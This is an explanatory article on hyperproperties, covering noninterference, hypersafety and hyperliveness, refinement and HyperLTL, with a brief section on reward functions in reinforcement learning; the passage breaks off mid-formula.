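# Hyperproperties: specifying and verifying what a system's runs must satisfy together

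## Requirements on one run and requirements on all runs together

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce, rather than on each run by itself. An ordinary requirement, such as "the program never divides by zero", can be checked for each run using only that run's record. "The public output does not depend on the secret" is a hyperproperty, because the record of a run with one secret does not show what the output would have been with another.

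Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the word "hyperproperty" in 2008, in work on a general theory of security policies. Requirements of this form are much older than the word, and many have nothing to do with security. The examples in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) include robustness, which requires that a disturbance not push a system far from its expected behavior. They also include the requirement that any two code words in an error-resistant code differ in some minimum number of places. A single code word cannot violate this requirement, because it applies only to pairs of words.

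### States, traces and systems

A state is a snapshot of whatever matters about a system at one moment, such as the contents of its memory, the message it has just sent or the time on its clock. A trace records one run as a sequence of states. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2008) leave the contents of a state open, so that users of the theory can include whatever a given requirement mentions. They take traces to be infinite. If a run ends, they repeat its last state forever, so the same definitions cover both programs that halt and servers that never do.

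A system is a non-empty set T of traces, one for each course a run could take. This definition does not include the source code, so two programs with the same possible traces count as the same system.

A trace property is also a set of traces, namely those that some requirement allows. A system T meets the trace property P if every trace of T is in P, in symbols T ⊆ P. The first example that Clarkson and Schneider give is the policy that a system may not write to the network after it has read a file. Written out, it is the set

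NRW = { t : there are no positions i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write },

where t[i] stands for the state at position i of the trace t. To judge a run, one goes through its record, finds the first file read and looks for a network write after it. What the program does on other occasions makes no difference to the verdict.

Some trace properties are harder to check than this one. Guaranteed service, for example, requires that every request eventually gets a response. No finite part of a run can prove that a response will never come, so an observer may never learn whether the run meets the requirement. Guaranteed service is still a trace property, because whether an infinite trace satisfies it depends only on that trace.

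A system meets a trace property P when T ⊆ P, so it still meets P if a developer removes some of its possible runs. If two systems each meet P, so does any system each of whose traces comes from one or the other, because P allows all of those traces.

### A service with a secret bit

Suppose a service reads a secret bit h, outputs a public bit y, and then stops. The pair (h, y) can represent its whole trace. A deterministic service gives one fixed output for each value of h, so it can behave in only four ways.

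| Service | Trace when h = 0 | Trace when h = 1 | What y tells an observer about h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | nothing |
| Always 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | nothing |
| Copy | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | everything |
| Negation | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | everything |

The last column assumes that the observer knows which of the four services is running, the cautious assumption in security. An observer who knows that the service negates the bit can recover h by flipping y.

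Suppose the owner of the service wants noninterference, which means that secret inputs must have no effect on what a public observer sees. "Always 0" and "always 1" meet this requirement, but "copy" and "negation" do not. Can a trace property allow the first two and rule out the other two?

No trace property can express noninterference. Suppose that some trace property P did, so that a service meets P exactly when it does not leak. "Always 0" does not leak, so P must contain both of its traces, (0, 0) and (1, 0). "Always 1" does not leak either, so P must also contain (0, 1) and (1, 1). P therefore contains all four possible traces, including the traces of "copy", (0, 0) and (1, 1), so "copy" meets P. But "copy" reveals the secret to the observer, which contradicts the assumption about P.

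The fault in "copy" is that y changes when h changes, which can be seen only by comparing its two traces. Each trace alone also occurs in a harmless service, (0, 0) in "always 0" and (1, 1) in "always 1". An auditor who has the complete record of one run, including the secret, therefore has no grounds to condemn the service.

A trace property can rule out every leak only by prescribing the public output in advance. For example, "the output is 0" is a trace property, and every service that meets it keeps the secret, but it also forbids the service that always outputs 1, which is just as safe. The same problem arises for any trace property P that rules out every leak. If P allows one output when h = 0 and a different output when h = 1, then a service that produces those two outputs meets P and leaks h. Prescribing the output loses nothing when the output is a bit that carries no information.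 For a real service with public inputs, however, the property would have to specify the right answer to every public input, even though the owner only wanted to require that the answer not depend on the secret.

The proof depends on what a trace records. If each record also contained the output the service would have given for the other value of h, one record would be enough to expose a leak, but that record would describe two runs.

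### Sets of sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider move the judgement up one level, from traces to systems. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. Each member of H is a system that the requirement allows, and a system T meets H if it is one of those members, in symbols T ∈ H. Among the four services, noninterference is the hyperproperty

NI = { {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, {(0, 1), (1, 1)} },

with "always 0" as its first member and "always 1" as its second. "Copy", as the set {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, is not a member, even though each of its traces turns up in one. For systems of any size nobody writes out such a list. One states a condition that compares traces, here "any two traces in T have the same y", and the hyperproperty is the set of all systems that satisfy the condition.

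The extra level of sets allows many more distinctions. The bit service's four traces can form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so it has 16 trace properties. A hyperproperty is a set of these sets, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hyperproperties.

Every trace property P has a corresponding hyperproperty, written [P], which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. The lift must allow exactly the systems that P allows. P allows a system T when T ⊆ P, so [P] is the power set of P, the set of all its subsets. For "the output is 0", P is {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, and [P] has four members: P itself, which is the system "always 0"; {(0, 0)} and {(1, 0)}, which are services that only ever receive one value of the secret; and the empty set, which corresponds to no system. Trace properties are therefore, strictly speaking, a special case of hyperproperties, but "hyperproperty" usually means a requirement that is not the lift of any trace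 property.

Secrets are not the only source of such requirements. Service contracts often set a limit on response time, and Clarkson and Schneider point out that the wording decides what kind of requirement the limit is. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property, since each run either keeps to it or does not. "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty. Take nine runs with response times of around half a second and a tenth run with a response time of three seconds. The overall mean is about 0.75 seconds and the second contract holds, although the slow run breaks the first one. Whether three seconds is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. (Their formula treats all traces as equally likely; if some runs are more common than others, the definition needs probabilities as well.)

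Clarkson and Schneider argue that going beyond hyperproperties, to sets of sets of sets of traces, would gain nothing. Each system either meets a given requirement or fails it, and the set of systems that meet it is already a hyperproperty. They also consider requirements on several systems together, such as diversity, where a group of programs must do the same job with different implementations so that they do not all share one weakness. They treat the group as a single system whose states are tuples, with one entry for each program, and diversity is then a hyperproperty of that system. The argument assumes that a set of traces captures everything relevant about a system, and they leave open whether it holds for other models of computation.

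### Where the idea came from

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They wanted a simple language for stating what a secure system must achieve, separate from any description of how the system works. Their definition concerns a machine that several users share. A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if, for every sequence of commands, u receives the same output after the full sequence as after the sequence with G's commands deleted. SRI International, the California research institute where they worked, credits the theory with providing the formal basis for military multilevel security policies, under which people with different clearances use the same computer.

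The definition compares two runs, one with the secret activity and one without it. The standard theory of specifications at the time could not express such a comparison. In the framework of Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, a property was a set of traces, and each run was checked against that set on its own.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) starts from this mismatch. John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted to know which security guarantees still hold when engineers connect secure components into a larger system. A theorem by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport answered questions of that sort, but only for properties in the Alpern–Schneider sense. McLean showed that the theorem did not cover a family of security requirements. He wrote that they are properties of trace sets, "i.e., sets of trace sets", which is how hyperproperties were later defined.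 He credited a colleague, Jim Gray, with first pointing out to him that these requirements are not trace properties.

McLean's proof works in the opposite direction from the one about the four services. It starts from a system with every possible trace, which is secure in the sense he was studying because any public behaviour can occur together with any secret behaviour. He then keeps only the traces in which each secret input reappears one step later as public output. Because these traces are a subset of the original ones, the new system meets every trace property that the full system meets, yet it reveals the secrets. In the bit service, the full system may output either bit whatever h is, so it has all four traces. Removing (0, 1) and (1, 0) leaves "copy".

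Programmers often begin with a loose specification that permits many behaviours and narrow it in steps, expecting each step to preserve what they have already proved. This process, called refinement, preserves trace properties but can violate hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit h. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer refines the system so that it always outputs h, the refinement is valid but the system now leaks the secret.

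McLean's requirements are "possibilistic", meaning that they concern which combinations of secret and public behaviour can occur, not how often they do. This is a weakness, because a service can pass the possibilistic test and still let an observer guess the secret almost every time. For example, a service that outputs the secret bit h in 99 runs out of 100 and the opposite bit in the other passes because it has all four traces. McLean acknowledged that such models have limitations but defended them as simpler than probabilistic models.

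Abadi and Lamport had noticed that average response time over all executions is not a property of traces, but they did not seem to regard this as serious, since the average over one long trace is a good substitute. McLean saw no comparably neat substitute within a single trace for the confidentiality requirements. The four services are a small example that supports his view, because the only trace property that admits both safe services admits everything.

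Fourteen years later, a paper by Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word "hyperproperty" and a theory for requirements of any kind on sets of traces. They checked a range of existing definitions of secure information flow and found that all of them were hyperproperties and not trace properties. There is no agreed definition of an information-flow policy, so they did not treat this as proof, but they took it as a sign that information flow is a matter of correlations between executions. They also sorted hyperproperties into classes, such as k-safety, where at most k traces are enough to demonstrate a violation. They completed the expanded version of the paper, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), in October 2009, and it appeared in the *Journal of Computer Security* in 2010. It extends the definitions to systems not usually described as sets of traces, including state machines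 and probabilistic systems, by encoding their descriptions as sets of traces.

### Policies, environments and reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a probability distribution over starting states. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, call these four parts the environment. A policy π gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. When the agent follows a policy, the result is a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, an alternating sequence of states and actions, which is the field's name for a trace. The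 model is complete with a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the agent is supposed to maximise J(π), the average return over the trajectories that π produces.

The bit service fits this model. The environment draws h with a fair coin, the agent's only relevant action is to choose y, and the process then moves to an end state without further reward. A policy is a pair of probabilities, those of answering 1 when h is 0 and when h is 1. The four deterministic services are the policies in which each probability is 0 or 1. If the reward is 1 when y equals h and 0 otherwise, then J is 1 for "copy", 1/2 for "always 0" and "always 1", and 0 for "negation". The reward function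 thus ranks the policies, with "always 0" and "always 1" tied. Such a ranking of all policies is called a policy ordering, which is what Subramani and colleagues take an objective to express.

This ordering puts a leaky service first because the reward function rewards leaking. It is less obvious whether a better-designed reward function could rank the two safe services above the two leaky ones.

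### Two works on learned systems

The question matters in practice because developers state most reinforcement learning objectives as reward functions, while people who care about safety often want other kinds of guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world, says that a safety specification may include hyperproperties and other requirements that "reward functions cannot typically express". It cites several works in support, including two that approach the issue differently.

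The older of them, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys requirements for neural networks. They observed that interest in verifying networks was growing fast, while hardly anyone had written about what exactly to verify. They collected the requirements that researchers had stated, openly or implicitly, in work on designing, attacking and verifying networks. They grouped these by meaning and then, more briefly, by whether one input with its output is enough to reveal a violation or whether several are needed. This second grouping rests on examples, without formal proofs. They found that hyperproperties are common in machine learning and include several of the field's standard requirements.

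Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways of stating an objective, from ordinary reward functions to a direct ranking of all policies. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first method can express every policy ordering that the second can. Ordinary reward functions cannot express many orderings that other methods can. These results are about rankings of policies, while those of Seshia and colleagues are about sets of allowed systems. Applying the results on rankings to a requirement such as noninterference therefore requires first deciding which ranking of policies the requirement amounts to.

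## Deciding what kind of requirement it is

Different requirements call for different evidence. One bad run may be enough to show a violation, or it may take two runs side by side, or no finite amount of testing may settle the matter. Three questions, asked in order, show which case applies:

1. Can one run break the requirement?
2. If not, can a finite set of partial runs break it, and how many runs does that take?
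3. Can a system that meets the requirement stop meeting it when a developer removes some of its possible behaviours?

The answers place the requirement in a class. Clarkson and Schneider based these classes on the older division of trace properties into safety and liveness. They extended it from sets of traces to sets of sets of traces.

### Can one run break it?

A requirement is a trace property if every system that violates it has at least one run that is enough to establish the violation, whatever the system's other runs are. The next question is whether the violation becomes evident at a definite point in that run.

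Leslie Lamport introduced safety properties informally in 1977 as requirements that something bad never happens. Formally, a trace property S is a safety property if every infinite trace outside S has a finite beginning m such that no infinite trace starting with m is in S. An observer can therefore detect a violation in finite time, and nothing that happens later can make up for it. The ban on writing to the network after reading a file is a safety property, because a run breaks the rule at the moment of the write.

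A liveness property requires that something good happen. Formally, L is a liveness property if every finite trace is the beginning of some infinite trace in L. Guaranteed service is an example, since a request that has not been answered yet can still be answered later. The good thing can also be an endless series of events, as in the liveness property "the program makes progress infinitely often."

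Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that any trace property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, so that a run satisfies the property exactly when it satisfies both parts. The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. To prove the safety part, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad thing. To prove the liveness part, one finds a quantity that keeps falling as the program runs and cannot fall forever.

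### Can a finite set of partial runs break it?

For requirements that no single run can break, Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches the system's states as they appear and can reset the system at any time to start a new run. At any moment the observer has seen finitely many runs, each up to some point, so an observation M is a finite set of finite traces. A system T extends M, written M ≤ T, if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace of T. T may also have traces the observer has not seen.

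A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if every violation shows in such an observation and no further runs can repair it:

if T ∉ H, then there is an observation M ≤ T such that T′ ∉ H for every T′ with M ≤ T′.

If M can always be chosen to have at most k traces, H is k-safety. The 1-safety requirements are the ordinary safety properties. Any 2-safety requirement is also 3-safety, because a set of at most two traces also has at most three. The smallest k that works is therefore the informative one.

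Observational determinism requires that any two runs with the same public start look the same to a public observer. It is a 2-safety requirement because two runs that start the same publicly and later look different to that observer are enough to show a violation. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020) work through a closely related property in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, which requires equal public outputs for as long as the public inputs are equal. In their example, two runs receive the same input at each of three steps. Both produce the output signal at the first two steps, but only one does at the third. Those three steps prove the violation, whatever either run does afterwards.

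The same reasoning applies to requirements that have nothing to do with secrecy. Wayne's essay *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* describes two threads that each read a shared counter, add one and write the result back. The counter starts at 0. It ends at 2 if one thread finishes before the other begins, and at 1 if both read it before either writes. Suppose the only requirement is that every run ends with the same value. A run that ends at 1 can't show a violation by itself, because all the others might end at 1 too, so a tester would also need a run that ends at 2.

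Some violations take more than two runs to show. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, so that anyone with all k can reconstruct it, and the system can output shares. The owner requires that the system never output all k shares, counting across all its runs. If each run outputs only one share, showing a violation takes k runs, because k − 1 runs reveal at most k − 1 shares, and a system that outputs only those is acceptable. If some runs output several shares, fewer runs are enough. No violation takes more than k runs to show, so the requirement is k-safety.

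Now suppose the owner leaves k open and requires that, whatever k is, the system never output all the shares of a secret split k ways. Every violation still shows in finitely many runs, so this is hypersafety. But it is not k-safety for any fixed k. If someone proposes 1,000 runs as always enough, a secret split into 1,001 shares may come out one share per run, and 1,000 runs then show nothing wrong. (A system must meet the requirement for every k, so the hyperproperty is an intersection. Clarkson and Schneider's formula has a union sign, which would admit a system that protects splits of only one size.)

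### Requirements that no finite observation can break

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if every observation, meaning a finite set of partial runs, has an extension in H. Whatever an observer has seen so far, some system that satisfies H could have produced it. The only requirement that is both hypersafety and hyperliveness is the trivial one that every system meets.

"Some run terminates" is hyperliveness, because even after an observer has watched a thousand runs that are all still going, another run might stop. It is not a trace property, because a run that never stops is acceptable as long as some other run stops. The nearest trace property, "every run terminates", is stricter.

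A limit on mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness for a similar reason. Suppose the limit is one second and an observer has recorded ten responses of about three seconds each. Another 23 responses of about a tenth of a second would bring the mean down to about 0.98 seconds. Enough quick responses can bring the mean under the limit no matter how slow the recorded ones were. Hyperliveness is a property of the requirement, not of a particular system. A given system may have no quick runs, but an observer who sees only finitely many runs cannot rule them out. In practice, as Wayne notes, people usually study mean response time with probabilistic models and not as a hyperproperty.

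Generalised noninterference is harder to classify by intuition. It extends noninterference to systems that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. In McLean's version, for any two traces t₁ and t₂, the system must have a trace t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. Every public behaviour is then compatible with every secret. A version of the bit service with all four traces meets this requirement. "Copy" fails because it has (0, 0) and (1, 1) but lacks (1, 0) and (0, 1).

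An observer who has seen (0, 0) and (1, 1) still cannot conclude that the service fails, because the missing traces may be among those not yet seen. The violation is the absence of a trace, and an outside observer cannot see that a system is unable to produce a trace. Clarkson and Schneider considered definitions of an observation that would also record absences, but rejected them for this reason. Generalised noninterference is therefore not hypersafety. It is hyperliveness, because adding the missing traces to any observation makes it satisfy the requirement.

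Looking only at the comparison between traces can easily lead to the wrong classification. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that the condition relating t₁, t₂ and t₃ is itself a safety property, since any mismatch in t₃ shows at a definite step. The requirement is hyperliveness because a suitable t₃ must exist.

The class can also depend on what the observer knows about the system. If the bit service is deterministic, each value of h has only one output, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) together rule out the two missing traces and prove the leak. For such cases, Clarkson and Schneider restrict the definitions to a chosen kind of system. Goguen and Meseguer's original noninterference, for example, is hypersafety among deterministic state machines but not among systems in general. Probabilistic noninterference requires each public behaviour to have the same probability whatever the secret is.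 When each trace also records the probabilities of its steps, this requirement is hypersafety for systems with finitely many states. With infinitely many states it is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness, because there may be no finite set of traces that determines the probability of a public behaviour.

A requirement on the amount of leakage can be hypersafety or hyperliveness. Clarkson and Schneider classify "every series of experiments leaks less than k bits" as hypersafety. "The channel capacity is k bits" is hyperliveness, because capacity is a long-run rate that later behaviour can always change. For deterministic programs, *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that lower bounds on leakage are hyperliveness under three measures.

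### Splitting a requirement into two parts

Some requirements are neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. One example is what Clarkson and Schneider call termination-sensitive noninterference, which requires that runs with the same public input either all stop with the same public result or all run forever. If two such runs stop with different public results, no additional runs can undo the violation, so the requirement is not hyperliveness. A program can also violate it by stopping for one secret and running forever for another. An observer never learns that the second run will not stop, so the requirement is not hypersafety either.

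Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety requirement and a hyperliveness requirement. Their proof constructs both parts:

- Safe(H) contains the systems T for which every observation M ≤ T has an extension in H. A system outside Safe(H) has produced an observation that no further runs can repair, so Safe(H) is hypersafety.
- Live(H) contains the systems that are in H or outside Safe(H). Take any observation. If it has an extension in H, that extension is in Live(H). If it has none, all its extensions are outside Safe(H) and so in Live(H). Either way the observation has an extension in Live(H), which is therefore hyperliveness.

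Every system in H is also in Safe(H), because the system itself extends each of its observations. A system in both Safe(H) and Live(H) must be in H, so the intersection is exactly H.

For termination-sensitive noninterference, Safe(H) is the weaker requirement that any two runs that stop and had the same public input have the same public result. Live(H) as constructed is an odd requirement, since a system can meet it by violating the safety part. A more natural choice is the requirement that the public input alone determines whether a run stops, which is also hyperliveness and has the same intersection with Safe(H). Many practical requirements already come as separate safety and liveness parts. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a medical information system that must keep records confidential, which is hypersafety if confidentiality means observational determinism, and must eventually notify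 patients when someone reads their records, which is liveness.

A trace property divides into two parts, each with its own proof method. Clarkson and Schneider had a comparable method only for k-safety and left the rest open. Later proof systems go further. One is Hyper Hoare Logic, a logic for proving hyperproperties of programs, which is included in the survey *Formalization of security* (2026). Dardinier and Müller used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the logic's rules prove only true statements and are complete.

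### Can removing behaviours break it?

Refinement removes traces, which is how it turned the system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit h into one that leaks. The original system has all four traces of the bit service, so an observer who sees y = 1 cannot exclude either value of h. Refining it to always output h removes (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the observer can then infer h from y. The original system met generalised noninterference because certain traces existed, and ordinary refinement need not preserve them.

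A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if removing traces from a system in H always leaves a system in H:

if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H.

When a requirement is subset-closed, developers can refine a system that satisfies it without causing a violation. Observational determinism is subset-closed because removing traces cannot create a pair that differs. Every other hypersafety requirement is subset-closed too. If a refined system T′ violated one, it would contain a bad observation M. The original system T has all the traces of T′, so it would also contain M and violate the requirement.

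To show that a requirement is not hypersafety, it is therefore enough to find a system that meets it and one or more traces whose removal breaks it. A system with t₁, t₂ and the t₃ that they need meets generalised noninterference, but removing t₃ breaks it. The service with nine runs of about half a second and one of three seconds meets the mean response time requirement, but removing the nine quick runs breaks it. Not every subset-closed requirement is hypersafety, though. Guaranteed service is a counterexample, since it is subset-closed, as all trace properties are, but not hypersafety.

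The way a requirement is written can also affect what kind it is. The set NI for the bit service had two members, the systems "always 0" and "always 1". It is not subset-closed as written, because it leaves out services that only ever receive one value of the secret. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a work on secure compilation, repairs a similar small example by adding every subset of the existing members. For NI, that means adding the four one-trace sets and the empty set. The enlarged requirement still excludes "copy" and "negation".

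An owner could avoid the refinement problem by requiring observational determinism. The system that outputs 0, 1 or h would then fail before any refinement, because its public output varies. But observational determinism also forbids harmless variation, such as the varying output of a service that ignores h and reports the result of a coin toss. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for wanting to allow such variation. A scheduler may run threads in an unpredictable order that has nothing to do with secrets, and designers often use an open choice to represent unknown probabilities. Generalised noninterference allows both, but developers must check it again after each refinement.

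Another remedy is to keep the requirement and restrict refinement. Attiya and Enea proposed strong observational refinement, which preserves every hyperproperty even when an adversary controls the scheduling. One way to prove it is forward simulation, which matches each step of the detailed program with steps of the specification. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows by example that forward simulation alone does not preserve hyperliveness when runs are infinite, and adds a progress condition under which it does.

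### Replacing a mean by a limit on each run

The most common misclassification is to replace a condition on all runs together with a similar-sounding condition on each run. Suppose a contract limits the mean response time over all runs to one second, and a developer implements it as "every response arrives within one second". Clarkson and Schneider point out that the new requirement is an ordinary safety property. The per-run requirement is attractive because a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as a request has waited more than a second.

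It is also stricter. Every system that keeps each response within one second meets the required mean, but the service with nine quick runs and one of three seconds meets the contract and still fails the developer's check. A supplier who is shown the slow run can fairly reply, in Wayne's words, "that's just an outlier". The limit is a legitimate way to guarantee the mean, provided everyone understands that failing it does not prove a breach of contract.

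A limit on the mean response time within each run is a third requirement, and it is a trace property but not a safety property. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), which extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no properties to numerical ones, shows that finitely many observations of a run can never rule out an upper or lower bound on its average response time. The rest of an infinite run can still bring the average to any value. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the average so far exceeds one second therefore enforces a different requirement, that the running average never exceed one second.

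### From answers to classes

No algorithm can classify every requirement. In *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022) proved this for HyperLTL, a widely used logic for hyperproperties. They showed that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula expresses a hypersafety property is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do. To classify a particular requirement, one has to find either a bad observation or an argument that further runs could repair any observation.

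Beutner and colleagues also use the fact that if any system meets a hypersafety requirement, then some system with a single trace meets it. A hypersafety requirement therefore cannot force a system to offer varied behaviour, and "always 0" does not leak its secret but does nothing useful. The owner has to state separately what the service should do.

| What can break the requirement? | Can removing behaviours break it? | Class | Example | What the class allows |
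|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one run | No | Safety (1-safety) | No network write after a file read | Stop a run at the violation; prove with an invariant; refine freely |
| One run, but no finite part of it | No | Liveness | Guaranteed service | Prove with a quantity that cannot fall forever; refine freely; no finite record refutes it |
| At most k partial runs | No | k-safety | Observational determinism (k = 2); never revealing all k shares | Refute with k runs; reduce to ordinary safety on k copies of the system; refine freely |
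| Finitely many partial runs, with no fixed limit | No | Hypersafety, but not k-safety for any k | Never revealing all shares, with k left open | Refute with finitely many runs; refine freely; no fixed number of copies is enough |
| No finite set of partial runs | Yes | Hyperliveness, not subset-closed | Generalised noninterference; mean response time over all runs; "some run terminates" | Prove from knowledge of the whole system; check again after ordinary refinement; no finite set of runs refutes it |
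| Finitely many partial runs for some violations, but not for others | Not in this example | Neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness | Termination-sensitive noninterference | Split into two parts; test the hypersafety part on finite runs and prove the other separately |

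## Writing the requirement in a formal logic

Before a tool can check a requirement, someone has to write it in a language with an exact meaning. Clarkson and Schneider's theory defines what a hyperproperty is but doesn't provide one. For trace properties, the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977.

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the program reads a file". They combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time. X φ means that φ holds at the next position of the trace, F φ that it holds now or at some later position, and G φ that it holds now and at every later position. The ban on network writes after a file read becomes

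G (read → X G ¬write),

and guaranteed service becomes G (request → F response).

A system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its traces does, so every LTL formula describes a trace property. Noninterference is not a trace property, so LTL cannot express it.

The richer logic CTL* has quantifiers over runs, with A for "on all paths", but writing two of them in a row does not let a formula compare two runs. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) explain in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* that in a formula AAφ, the second A picks a new path and φ refers only to that one. The first path has "left scope", and the formula has no name for it.

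### HyperLTL

Clarkson and colleagues solved the problem by naming the traces. A formula of their logic, HyperLTL, begins with quantifiers over the traces in the system's set T, followed by an LTL formula in which each proposition is labeled with the name of a trace.

| Formula | When it is true at position i |
|---|---|
| ∀π. φ | φ is true whichever trace of T the name π stands for |
| ∃π. φ | φ is true for at least one choice of π from T |
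| a_π | proposition a is true in state i of trace π |
| ¬φ | φ is false at position i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at position i |
| X φ | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some position k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to k − 1 |

The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F¬φ. The weak until, φ W ψ, is like φ U ψ but also allows ψ never to happen, provided φ holds forever. All the named traces share one position i, so X moves them all forward together.

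For the bit service, let h mean "the secret is 1" and y "the output is 1", and let each trace repeat its single state forever. Noninterference is then

∀π. ∀π′. G (y_π ↔ y_π′).

"Copy" fails when π is (0, 0) and π′ is (1, 1), because y differs at the first position. "Always 0" passes because every pair of its runs agrees on y. The formula does not mention h because this service has no public input, so any two of its runs should look alike, including runs with different secrets.

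If there is a public input l and a public output o, only runs with the same input need to agree. Observational determinism is

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

The condition on l has no G in front of it, so it applies only to the first state. That suits a program that reads its input at the start. A server that takes a new input at every step would fail for a harmless reason, since two clients can send the same first message and different ones later. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025), in *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts*, put a G on both sides, so that the outputs must agree if the inputs agree throughout. But then a pair of runs whose outputs differ at step 1 is not a violation if their inputs differ at step 100. Writing (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′) after the two quantifiers requires the outputs to be equal until the inputs first differ, if they ever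 do.

Generalised noninterference needs a third trace, π″, which takes its secrets from π and its public behaviour from π′:

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″)).

A shorter formula with a similar purpose, noninference, requires that every run have a counterpart with the same public behaviour and a dummy value as its secret:

∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)).

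Noninference can hold even when an output reveals the secret. Suppose the bit service outputs 1 when h is 1, and either bit when h is 0. Its traces are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each has a counterpart with h = 0 and the same output. The service therefore meets noninference, but an observer who sees the output 0 knows that the secret is 0. The service violates generalised noninference because the trace (1, 0) is missing.

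Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, use a conference reviewing system to show how the choice of formula matters. The observer is a reviewer, who may see the reviews and decisions for his own articles but not those for other articles. They tried three rules for the editor, in models with up to three reviewers and three articles. When the editor always follows an article's most favourable review, noninterference holds. When the editor may follow any of the article's reviews, two runs with the same reviews can end in different decisions. Noninterference then fails even though nothing leaks, but generalised noninterference still holds. When the editor may also draw on reviews of other articles, for instance to keep to a quota, generalised noninterference also fails, and information does leak.

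### Quantifier alternation

A formula's quantifier alternation depth is the number of switches between "for all" and "there is" in its prefix. Observational determinism has depth 0, while noninference and generalised noninterference have depth 1.

If a formula has only "for all" quantifiers (alternation depth 0), a counterexample is a few traces that a person can inspect. Every such requirement is subset-closed. If the quantifier-free part expresses a safety property, the requirement is a k-safety property, where k is the number of quantifiers.

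Generalised noninterference has a "there is" after a "for all", so proving it means supplying a suitable third run for every pair of runs, and there may be infinitely many pairs. Refuting it means finding a pair and showing that no run of the system fits that pair. For finite systems, each further alternation between "for all" and "there is" adds an exponential to the worst-case complexity of an automatic check.

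Alternation also makes it harder to check, before building anything, whether any system could meet the specification. Finkbeiner reports that for formulas without alternation this problem is no harder than for LTL, but that it is undecidable for formulas with "for all" followed by "there is".

The order of the quantifiers also matters. For the bit service with all four traces, the formula ∀π. ∃π′. ¬(y_π ↔ y_π′) is true because every run has some run with the opposite output. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃π′. ∀π. ¬(y_π ↔ y_π′), which is false because it requires a run whose output differs from that of every run, including itself.

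### Requirements that need another logic

HyperLTL compares whole traces of true-or-false propositions. Some requirements depend on information that such traces leave out.

One is the point at which runs branch. Suppose a program makes two choices in a row and then shows an output l. The observer may learn the first choice, but must learn nothing about the second. Clarkson and colleagues express this in HyperCTL*, which allows quantifiers inside temporal operators:

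∀π. X ∀π′. X (l_π ↔ l_π′).

Here π′ branches off from π after the first step, so the formula compares only runs that made the same first choice. HyperLTL has no equivalent. For example, the first choice might fix the output in one program, and the second choice might fix it in another. If only the output is visible in the traces, both programs have the same set of traces, but only the first program meets the requirement.

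Physical systems produce continuous signals such as speed and pressure. An engineer may require that two runs of an engine controller stay within ε of each other for ten seconds if their inputs stay within δ. HyperSTL, which adds trace quantifiers to signal temporal logic, can express this:

∀π. ∀π′. G_[0,10] (|u_π − u_π′| ≤ δ) → G_[0,10] (|x_π − x_π′| ≤ ε),

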